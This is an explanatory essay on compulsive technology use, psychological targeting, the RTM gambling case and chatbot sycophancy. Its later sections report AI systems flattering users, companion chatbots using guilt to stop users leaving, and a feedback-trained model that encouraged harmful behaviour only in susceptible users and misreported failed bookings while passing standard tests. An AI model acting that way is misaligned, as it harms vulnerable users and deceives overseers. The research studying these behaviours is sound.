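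Anderson and Wood argue that most people who feel addicted to Instagram have a strong habit rather than an addiction. Anderson added in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the roughly 2% who met the criteria were only at risk of addiction, and that a professional would probably diagnose only some of them.

Calling social media use an addiction may itself do harm. In Anderson and Wood's experiment with 824 people, one group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about control and guilt. Anderson says their research found that thinking of social media use as a habit helps people make better choices and feel more in control. Cheng and colleagues found that people with problematic use were 2.1 times as likely to have seen posts about social media or phone addiction. The posts may have led some of them to see their own use as a problem, though people who already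 had a problem may also have looked for such posts.

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" to mean habit formation combined with self-control problems. Their results are compatible with Anderson and Wood's. Self-control problems could account for 31% of the time people spend on a group of apps even if only 2% of those people met clinical criteria, because many others could each lose half an hour a day. "Habit" is therefore a better word than "addiction" for most users, but the term doesn't mean they are content with their use or that the product played no part in forming the habit.

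A deeper objection is that critics blame design for problems that begin elsewhere. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, people who had recently been through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely as others to report problematic use, and those who had recently moved to a new city were about twice as likely. Wiesböck and colleagues cite research that links addictive use with depression, and heavier screen use with low family income. Someone who scrolls until three in the morning after a breakup may be awake because she is unhappy. If Facebook removed autoplay, she might watch television instead, and a child whose parents can't afford sports clubs would still have little else to do after school.

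Loneliness, distress and poverty probably explain part of compulsive use, but the "Digital Addiction" experiment shows that they don't explain all of it. "Digital Addiction" assigned the limits at random, so differences in these circumstances are unlikely to be why people with limits used the apps less and reported fewer symptoms of addiction. Changing what a phone allows can therefore help people whose circumstances stay the same, although the experiment doesn't show which feature caused their difficulty.

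Wiesböck and colleagues also argue that treating compulsive use as a disorder of individuals draws attention away from the companies that profit from that use. Distress can also strengthen the effect of a platform's design. For example, a lonely person may have more trouble leaving an endless feed.

Lonely people may also have more to lose from giving up an app completely. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, users who reported problematic use rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than similar users who didn't report it, and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts in the previous four weeks. Deactivating an account stops the notifications but cuts users off from friends they talk to there. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommended smaller controls, such as turning off notifications at bedtime.

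## How messages are matched to personality and moments of weakness

An app that holds someone's attention can also use it to sell them things or change their mind. Psychological targeting means fitting a message, or its timing, to a person's psychological profile. An advertiser might write a livelier slogan for extraverts, or send a discount on the evening when a customer is least able to refuse it. The evidence that such targeting works is weaker than its reputation suggests, and some psychological targeting is not manipulation.

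### What counts as manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) count an influence as manipulation only if it is intentional, covert and exploits a weakness in how someone decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. Persuasion gives her reasons to weigh, and coercion takes away her other options, but both usually happen in the open. They count lying as manipulation because a false belief steers her without her knowledge. A nutrition label isn't manipulation, but a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, though the benefit to them might justify it.

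An advert that is merely relevant passes this test easily. If a woman searches for running shoes and a shop then advertises them to her, she may not know how the shop found out, but the advert offers something she was looking for and doesn't exploit a weakness.

An advert matched to extraversion is harder to classify. Suppose a woman sees a lipstick advert about parties because software has guessed that she is outgoing, while quieter people see one about understated beauty. She can't tell that the company chose the slogan to suit her temperament. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether a taste for company counts as a weakness. Susser and colleagues count the particular hopes, fears and desires that make each person easier to steer as weaknesses, so they might say it does. On a narrower view, the slogan describes the lipstick in terms she likes, and she can judge it as well as she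 could have judged the other one. An insurance advert that frightens people a model has rated as anxious is closer to manipulation, because anxiety can distort how people judge risks.

Suppose a man has lost £300 in an evening and is betting more to win it back, which gamblers call chasing losses. He gets an offer of a free £10 bet on his phone. He knows this is an advert, but not that the company's software sent it because people with his pattern of betting tend to accept at this point. The offer exploits a weakness and the reason for its timing is hidden, so it meets two of the three conditions.

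The third condition, intention, is hard to apply if a model learned the timing from records of who responded, because perhaps nobody at the company meant to exploit anyone's losses. A strict reading of the definition would then let a company escape the charge of manipulation by automating it. It makes more sense to ask what the company built the system to do, which was to influence this man's betting, and what it knew or could easily have found out about how the system did it.

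Secrecy may also matter less than the definition implies. If the company told him in the offer that he is losing heavily and that people in his position usually accept, the influence would no longer be covert, so Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. But he might still accept and lose just as much. The offer seems wrong mostly because it exploits him.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation threatens people's autonomy, their capacity to make their own choices. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming that it does.

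### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known test of matching messages to personality is reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), for which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Advertisers could not target Facebook users directly by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to identify Likes typical of people at each end of a trait, then aimed adverts at people who had liked those things. According to an article by Stillwell, one of the researchers, one Like per person was enough to target them this way.

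In the first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, the researchers wrote one set of adverts for extraverts and another for introverts, and showed both sets to both audiences. The second campaign did the same for a crossword app, with adverts written for people high or low in openness. The third was for a puzzle game, and the researchers inferred from its existing fans' Likes that the target audience was introverted. They compared the company's usual advert, which promised action, with one inviting people to unwind after a hard day.

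| Product | People reached | Clicks | Purchases or installations | Gain in purchases or installations from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 10,346 | 390 | 54% |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 1,130 | 500 | 31% |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 3,173 | 1,837 | about 20% |

Matching also raised clicks by 38% for the crossword app and about 30% for the puzzle game.

These are large relative gains on a very small base. Only about one in 8,000 of the women who saw the beauty adverts bought anything. If half of the women saw a matched advert, a 54% gain means roughly 236 purchases instead of 154, or one extra sale for every 19,000 women who saw a matched advert. That could be worthwhile for a retailer, but it is far from control over anyone's behaviour. However, matching might work better with a more accurate profile, because a single Like is weak evidence of personality and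 many people in the "extraverted" audience were probably not extraverted.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson argued in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018) that the gains might not come from matching. The original researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook chose which members of each audience saw which advert, showing each advert to the people it expected to respond. The groups who saw the two adverts could therefore have differed from the start.

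Suppose an audience contains equal numbers of keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000, and reluctant ones, who buy at a rate of 10. Neither group cares which advert it sees. If Facebook shows the matched advert to an audience that is 80% keen shoppers and the mismatched one to an audience that is 20% keen shoppers, the purchase rates will be:

matched: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 per 100,000

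mismatched: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 per 100,000

The matched advert appears to sell 50% more, although the wording made no difference to anyone.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was "highly unlikely" to explain their results. The design of the first two campaigns partly supports this. Each advert did relatively better with the audience it was written for, so Facebook would have had to favour one advert among extraverts and the other among introverts. This could still have happened, for instance if a matched advert drew more clicks early on and so gave Facebook earlier data on whom to show it to. The design of the third campaign doesn't offer the same support, because it used only one audience.

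Facebook later offered advertisers a tool for split tests, but the problem remains. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that platforms still send different adverts to different kinds of user within such tests, based on what the adverts contain. According to *The A-B Test Deception*, a fair comparison needs a similar mix of users for every advert. An advertiser may not mind, since it profits whether a sale comes from better wording or from reaching people who were more likely to buy. But the difference is crucial for anyone asking whether matching a message to someone's personality changes their decision. The three campaigns are suggestive evidence that it does, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

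### What Cambridge Analytica did and didn't show

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz's and then Donald Trump's campaigns before the 2016 American election. It obtained data from a Facebook personality quiz that also collected information about quiz-takers' friends. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million users. Cambridge Analytica claimed it could combine such data with personality scores to write adverts for particular kinds of voter.

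Nobody knows whether this changed any votes. To find out, the company would have had to withhold the adverts from a random group of voters and compare them with the rest, and no such comparison has come to light. Britain's Information Commissioner, who seized the company's records, told Parliament in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard and that some people inside the company had doubted their accuracy. Trump campaign staff said they had not used the company's personality profiles.

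Kosinski, who had no connection with the company, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that his research with Matz confirmed that psychological targeting works as a tool of mass persuasion. But that research tested adverts for cosmetics and games, and people may be more loyal to a political party than to a cosmetics brand. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people voted for was zero, and even a 50% improvement on an effect close to zero would be tiny.

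Targeting can still help a campaign that has several messages to choose from. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues used survey experiments to find which message worked best on which kind of voter. In one of their two tests, targeting was on average about 70% more persuasive than the other strategies. But targeting by several characteristics worked no better than targeting by one, such as party, which counts against the idea that campaigns need an intimate psychological profile of each voter.

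### Persuasion by language models

Writing a separate advert for every personality used to be expensive, but a language model can do it in seconds. It can also argue with people one at a time. A chatbot that has information about its listener might persuade her because it adapts its case to her, or because it argues well with everyone. Researchers have to compare the same chatbot with and without that information to separate the two effects. Suppose a human changes people's opinions by 5 points on a 100-point scale, a chatbot by 8, and the same chatbot with a profile of the listener by 8.5. The chatbot with the profile then beats the human by 3.5 points, of which 3 come from better arguments and half a point from personalisation.

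Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree with it more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 64%.

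The 81% figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it personal facts about the participant. Without those facts, GPT-4 did not measurably outperform humans, which suggests that personalisation helped. But the study was too small to measure precisely how much, and the plausible values for the combined effect ranged from about 26% to 161%.

Larger studies have found smaller gains. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader made them no more persuasive on average. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Personalisation increased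 persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Trait matching has worked better in some studies of advertising. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT wrote for a reader's psychological profile were more influential than messages that were not, across experiments with 1,788 people. The experiments measured what people said about the messages and products, not what they bought.

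In politics, then, most of the persuasive power measured so far comes from the arguments, and a ban on profiling would leave it largely intact. But the studies may underestimate the effect of personalisation. Even a chatbot without a profile can adapt to what someone types, so the comparison groups may also have received personalised messages. The profiles came from short questionnaires, whereas a company may hold years of someone's behaviour or chats. The models tested are also well behind those now on sale.

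### Adverts for moments of distress

A person's susceptibility changes from hour to hour, so an advertiser may gain more by choosing the right moment than the right personality. In 2017 *The Australian* wrote about an internal Facebook document that staff had reportedly prepared for a large bank. According to Susser and colleagues, the document described how Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and activity when young people felt "defeated", "useless" or "a failure".

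Facebook called the report misleading. It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that it had never used the analysis, which was based on anonymous, aggregated data, to guide adverts. Susser and colleagues point out that Facebook did not deny being able to target teenagers in this way. The document is good evidence that staff thought such insights would interest an advertiser, but it doesn't show that any teenager received an advert because she felt worthless. It may also exaggerate what Facebook could detect, since researchers have had little success predicting teenagers' feelings from their private messages.

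Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. She gave the example of a girl deleting a selfie, which a cosmetics company might see as a good time to sell her something. Meta said that her testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

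Her account is first-hand evidence of what people at the company discussed, but she worked on policy, and only advertising records could prove that adverts ran this way. Her example shows that such targeting would need little psychology. The deletion of a selfie is recorded, so a system could react to it without inferring the user's mood.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Facebook had already tested whether it could change people's moods as well as detect them. For a week in January 2012, it altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users who viewed Facebook in English. Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeff Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

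Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time users opened their feed, Facebook randomly held back some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some negative posts for another. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts regardless of emotion, so any difference would not come simply from seeing fewer posts. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what users wrote.

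People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to just under the 51st. Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect this small would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

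Random assignment makes it very likely that the feed changed what people wrote, but word counts are a poor measure of how they felt. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a joke out of tact. The experiment also involved no targeting, since Facebook chose users at random rather than for their susceptibility. It therefore provides little evidence of how the same change would affect someone already in distress, whose reaction would barely shift an average over 689,003 people.

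Most of the controversy was about consent. The paper said users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Critics replied that agreeing to a general policy is very different from agreeing to an experiment on one's emotions. Kashmir Hill reported in *Forbes* that Facebook had added "research" to the policy's list of uses for data four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock had worked, had not required a full ethical review because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal then published an expression of concern about the lack of informed consent and of a chance to opt out.

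A company can ask for volunteers before a test and still publish the results, as later studies of Facebook did. Facebook's defenders argued that punishing it for publishing a test would encourage it to keep the next one secret, and they had a point. They also argued that Facebook changes its feed all the time, usually without knowing the emotional effects, but making frequent unannounced changes doesn't show that users agreed to any of them.

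### The profiling of a problem gambler

The central issue in an English case is also what a user has agreed to when she clicks "accept". The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, was a problem gambler who bet with Sky Betting and Gaming from 2017 and had overcome his problem by early 2019. He sued the company, alleging that it had profiled him and sent him offers that made him gamble and lose more. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), he alleged that its marketing emails came twice a day on average.

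The trial produced unusually detailed evidence of how a company can profile a vulnerable customer. Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that Sky Betting kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer and used people's responses to its marketing to shape what it sent next. RTM's heavy betting led its models to identify him as a "high-value" customer. The company also had a system for halting marketing to people at risk, but RTM never triggered it because the financial thresholds were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. Company witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to its marketing team might also be those most at risk of harm.

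Sky Betting could personalise offers without tracking customers across the internet, because it built its profiles mainly from their transactions. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the Court of Appeal found no evidence that the company had used cookies to personalise the offers the claimant complained about.

Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for RTM in the High Court in January 2025. He had clicked the buttons to accept cookies and marketing, but she found that he had done so without thinking about it and that his gambling had impaired his ability to choose. She concluded that his consent was not free enough to be valid, so the marketing and the profiling behind it were unlawful.

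The Court of Appeal overturned her decision in April 2026, holding that the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the customer did something that clearly signalled agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The court will judge this from the dealings between the company and the customer and from the general structure of their relationship. The customer's state of mind is irrelevant, and so is whether an addiction had weakened his judgment.

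Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, thought the High Court's approach would leave businesses unable to tell whose consent they could rely on. The law normally holds people with legal capacity to their decisions, even unwise ones. He thought it was for the legislature to act if the law protects problem gamblers too little. He also rejected a compromise proposed by Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, under which a customer's vulnerability could have counted if the company knew or ought to have known about it.

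Collins Rice had accepted that RTM "wanted the direct marketing material – even perhaps craved it". Warby cited this as a reason to think RTM might have consented. But in Frankfurt's terms, a person can crave something he wishes he did not want. Under an objective test of consent, a ticked box can be evidence of the craving, but it cannot show whether the person wished he did not have it.

The ruling doesn't establish that Sky Betting treated RTM lawfully. His claims that it used his data unfairly are still unresolved, and the Court of Appeal suggested that using someone's data might be unfair if a company knew, or should have known, that they could not choose freely. Sky Betting conceded that a gambling company can't rely on its own commercial interests to justify marketing to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler. Collins Rice made no finding on whether Sky Betting had such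 grounds, and no court has decided how much of RTM's gambling the marketing caused. In September 2026 the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) recorded that RTM had permission for part of a further appeal. The issues it lists include whether consent is purely objective.

Regulators have found it easier to act when a company's own records showed that a customer had asked to be left alone, because no one had to infer a vulnerability from the customer's behaviour. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the Gambling Commission fined Sky Betting £1.17 million in 2022 for sending promotions to people who had opted out of marketing or had asked the company to block them from betting.

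Customers who have not told a gambling company about a problem have less protection. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a negligence claim that the family of Luke Ashton, who died in 2021, had brought against TSE Malta, the company behind the betting exchange Betfair. Andrews (2026) summarises the reasoning in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*, an article from the barristers' chambers that represented the company. A gambling company has a duty to prevent psychiatric injury only if it could foresee the injury. It could probably do so only if it knew of a diagnosed gambling disorder or saw behaviour so extreme that it showed a total lack of control. The court also found that the evidence did not establish that Ashton had such a disorder, so it did not have to decide whether the company's conduct had contributed to his death.

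Both the fairness argument in RTM's case and the law of negligence depend on what a company knew or should have known. Implicit profiles make this hard to establish, because a company that never checks whether its model has learned to send offers to people chasing losses can say that it didn't know. How much protection gamblers get may therefore depend on whether courts expect a company that can predict who will accept a bonus to use the same data to identify who is in trouble.

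## How chatbots trained on user approval can foster dependence

Sky Betting had to work out from transactions which customers would accept a bonus, whereas a chatbot user may tell the chatbot that she is lonely, in debt or afraid that her husband is about to leave. The chatbot generates a reply for her, and its developer may have trained it partly on whether earlier users liked its answers. Critics fear that this combination fosters emotional dependence, in which a person comes to need the chatbot for comfort or guidance and finds it hard to be without it.

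### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A recommender system can only choose among existing items, but a chatbot can write new ones for a particular user. If a woman has stopped speaking to her sister, a chatbot can write a message in seconds telling her she was right, use the sister's name and try another argument if the woman objects.

Chatbots also get information about users more directly than feeds do. A feed's algorithm can only infer from viewing time that someone is unhappy, whereas people often tell a chatbot that they are unhappy and why. Confiding in a chatbot may itself build attachment. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, participants expressed dependence after they had disclosed their problems and received support. One man kept returning for advice about a girl he liked. This order doesn't prove that the support caused the dependence,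 because people in the most trouble may both disclose more and depend more on any source of support.

Some chatbots carry what they learn about a user into later conversations. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT saves most of its memories without being asked. These memories form an explicit profile, written in sentences instead of scores, with entries such as "has not spoken to her sister since March". Even with memory switched off, everything a user has typed in the current conversation shapes the next reply.

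### How training on ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text, train it on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters a great deal, as it does in a feed's ranking formula.

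Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a shop that sells only umbrellas. One answer warns him about dry summers and the other calls him a visionary. A simplified score might be:

score = accuracy + w × chance of a thumbs-up

| Answer | Accuracy | Chance of a thumbs-up | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

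In this invented example, the flattering answer scores higher once the weight w exceeds 1. The engineers who raised the weight may only have wanted to listen to users more. The man gives his thumbs-up within seconds, but it may take him a year to find out that nobody wants the umbrellas. Because training changes the model's general tendencies, a model that earned approval by flattering users about their business plans may also flatter them about their marriages.

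Researchers call this habit of telling users what they want to hear sycophancy, and experiments suggest that real people reward it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic model or a less flattering one. Those given the sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to,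 while people who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

### A model that singled out susceptible users

Most users might give a chatbot a low rating for encouraging something dangerous. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those low ratings would protect the minority of users who would not give them.

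The researchers used language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, they collected conversations, had the simulated users give especially good or bad ones a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and retrained the model on those ratings. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them.

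The team then changed the setup so that only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, while the other users were independent and preferred sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It learned to do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

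To see why a small minority was enough, suppose the susceptible 2% of users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of a warning 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 20% of the time and of a warning 80% of the time.

| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Warns everyone | 79.0% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

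Telling the two groups apart raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points, but training still favours it because it scores highest. A company looking at average approval would see a slight improvement.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety training did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in a ticket-booking setting it changed the form of the deception. Instead of learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, the model learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

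The researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people give it. They argued that testing on real users would be costly and might be unethical. Later experiments, including those on sycophancy, have partly filled this gap by showing that many people prefer agreeable chatbots, but they don't show a commercial chatbot learning to treat susceptible users differently. A developer looking for this would have to compare its model's replies to different kinds of user instead of relying on averages.

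### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case came soon after, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that memory sometimes made the effects worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

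User approval influenced OpenAI's decision to release the new version as well as its training. A small group of users in an A/B test liked it, and the automated tests looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engagement helped a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH win an A/B test. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees said users in the test were more likely to return daily to HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager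 to keep conversations going.

Users' ratings helped to shape several candidate models, and users' tendency to return helped OpenAI choose among them, though neither account says that OpenAI trained the model to maximise time spent. Even without such training, this process can spread a chatbot's habit to hundreds of millions of people if the habit makes them return. Public mockery then exposed the problem within days. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

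Milder flattery is harder to notice. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it remained the default into the summer. In August OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some people complained that they had lost a friend.

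OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for users who wanted it, then announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, and that many protested. Their protests show attachment to a particular model, but not how many of them were worse off because of that attachment.

### Replies to a user who says goodbye

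Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, use emotional appeals to stop people leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports tests of this practice. An app can detect that users are about to leave when they say goodbye. In the paper's older data from three chatbots, users did so in between 11% and 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

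The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six kinds of manipulation, including guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hints that the user would miss something, and language suggesting that the user could not leave without permission.

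| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave. The appeals came after only four exchanges on new accounts or in fresh conversations, so they did not depend on a long history with the user. The audit can't show whether the companies intended these replies, accidentally trained the models to produce them, or used training data containing fictional romances from which the models learned them.

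To test whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive a randomly chosen reply. People who received a polite farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who received "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. People stayed longer after every manipulative reply than after the polite one, even after "I exist solely for you" (42 seconds).

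Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages after the other manipulative farewells. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative farewell, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A company measuring engagement would count those messages as a success. The extra use was short, though, and the participants were new to the chatbot. A final experiment found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that tracked only the length of visits could lose customers without knowing why.

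### Trials of repeated use

Researchers need to follow people over more than one conversation to see whether they become dependent. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

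In a trial of ChatGPT, voice chatbots at first seemed to help with loneliness, but how much people used ChatGPT turned out to matter more than whether it spoke. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. The trial did not assign the amount of use at random, so lonelier people may have chatted more, and MIT Media Lab stated that these correlations were not causal. Since everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it also couldn't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

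Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. They found a pattern in the internal numbers of Llama-3.1-70B that went with humour, claims of feelings and interest in the user, then added or subtracted it as the model wrote:

new internal state = original state + λ × pattern

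At λ = 1 the model was very warm, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (personal matters or politics) and whether the model could use earlier conversations.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A developer that collects ratings after single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

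Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened slightly over the month even as they felt less understood. They were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) had the largest effects, while the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

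Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking each rose or fell, so random variation alone would have put about a quarter of people in each group. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

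The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated average effect was zero, and an effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The chatbot's memory made little difference to liking, attachment or health, although participants clearly noticed it and saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. Personal information also added little in the experiments on political persuasion. Here, attachment came mostly from a warm manner that worked on people in general. However, a month of short chats is a weak test of memory compared with years of confiding in a chatbot.

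Ibrahim and colleagues tested chatbot sycophancy in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations. People given an agreeable chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to it than people given a neutral one, and almost as inclined as they were to go to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. They may have been comparing friends, who sometimes disagree or are busy, with a chatbot that was always agreeable and available.

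### Loneliness and the benefits of talking

Chatbots do comfort people. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions of a chatbot improved mood immediately after a conversation more than cold ones did, though the effect weakened over the weeks. In a week-long study reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell, and it fell more among participants who sent more messages. Even brief relief is valuable to someone who has nobody to call in the middle of the night.

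Longer trials have found less benefit. A 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or human relationships.

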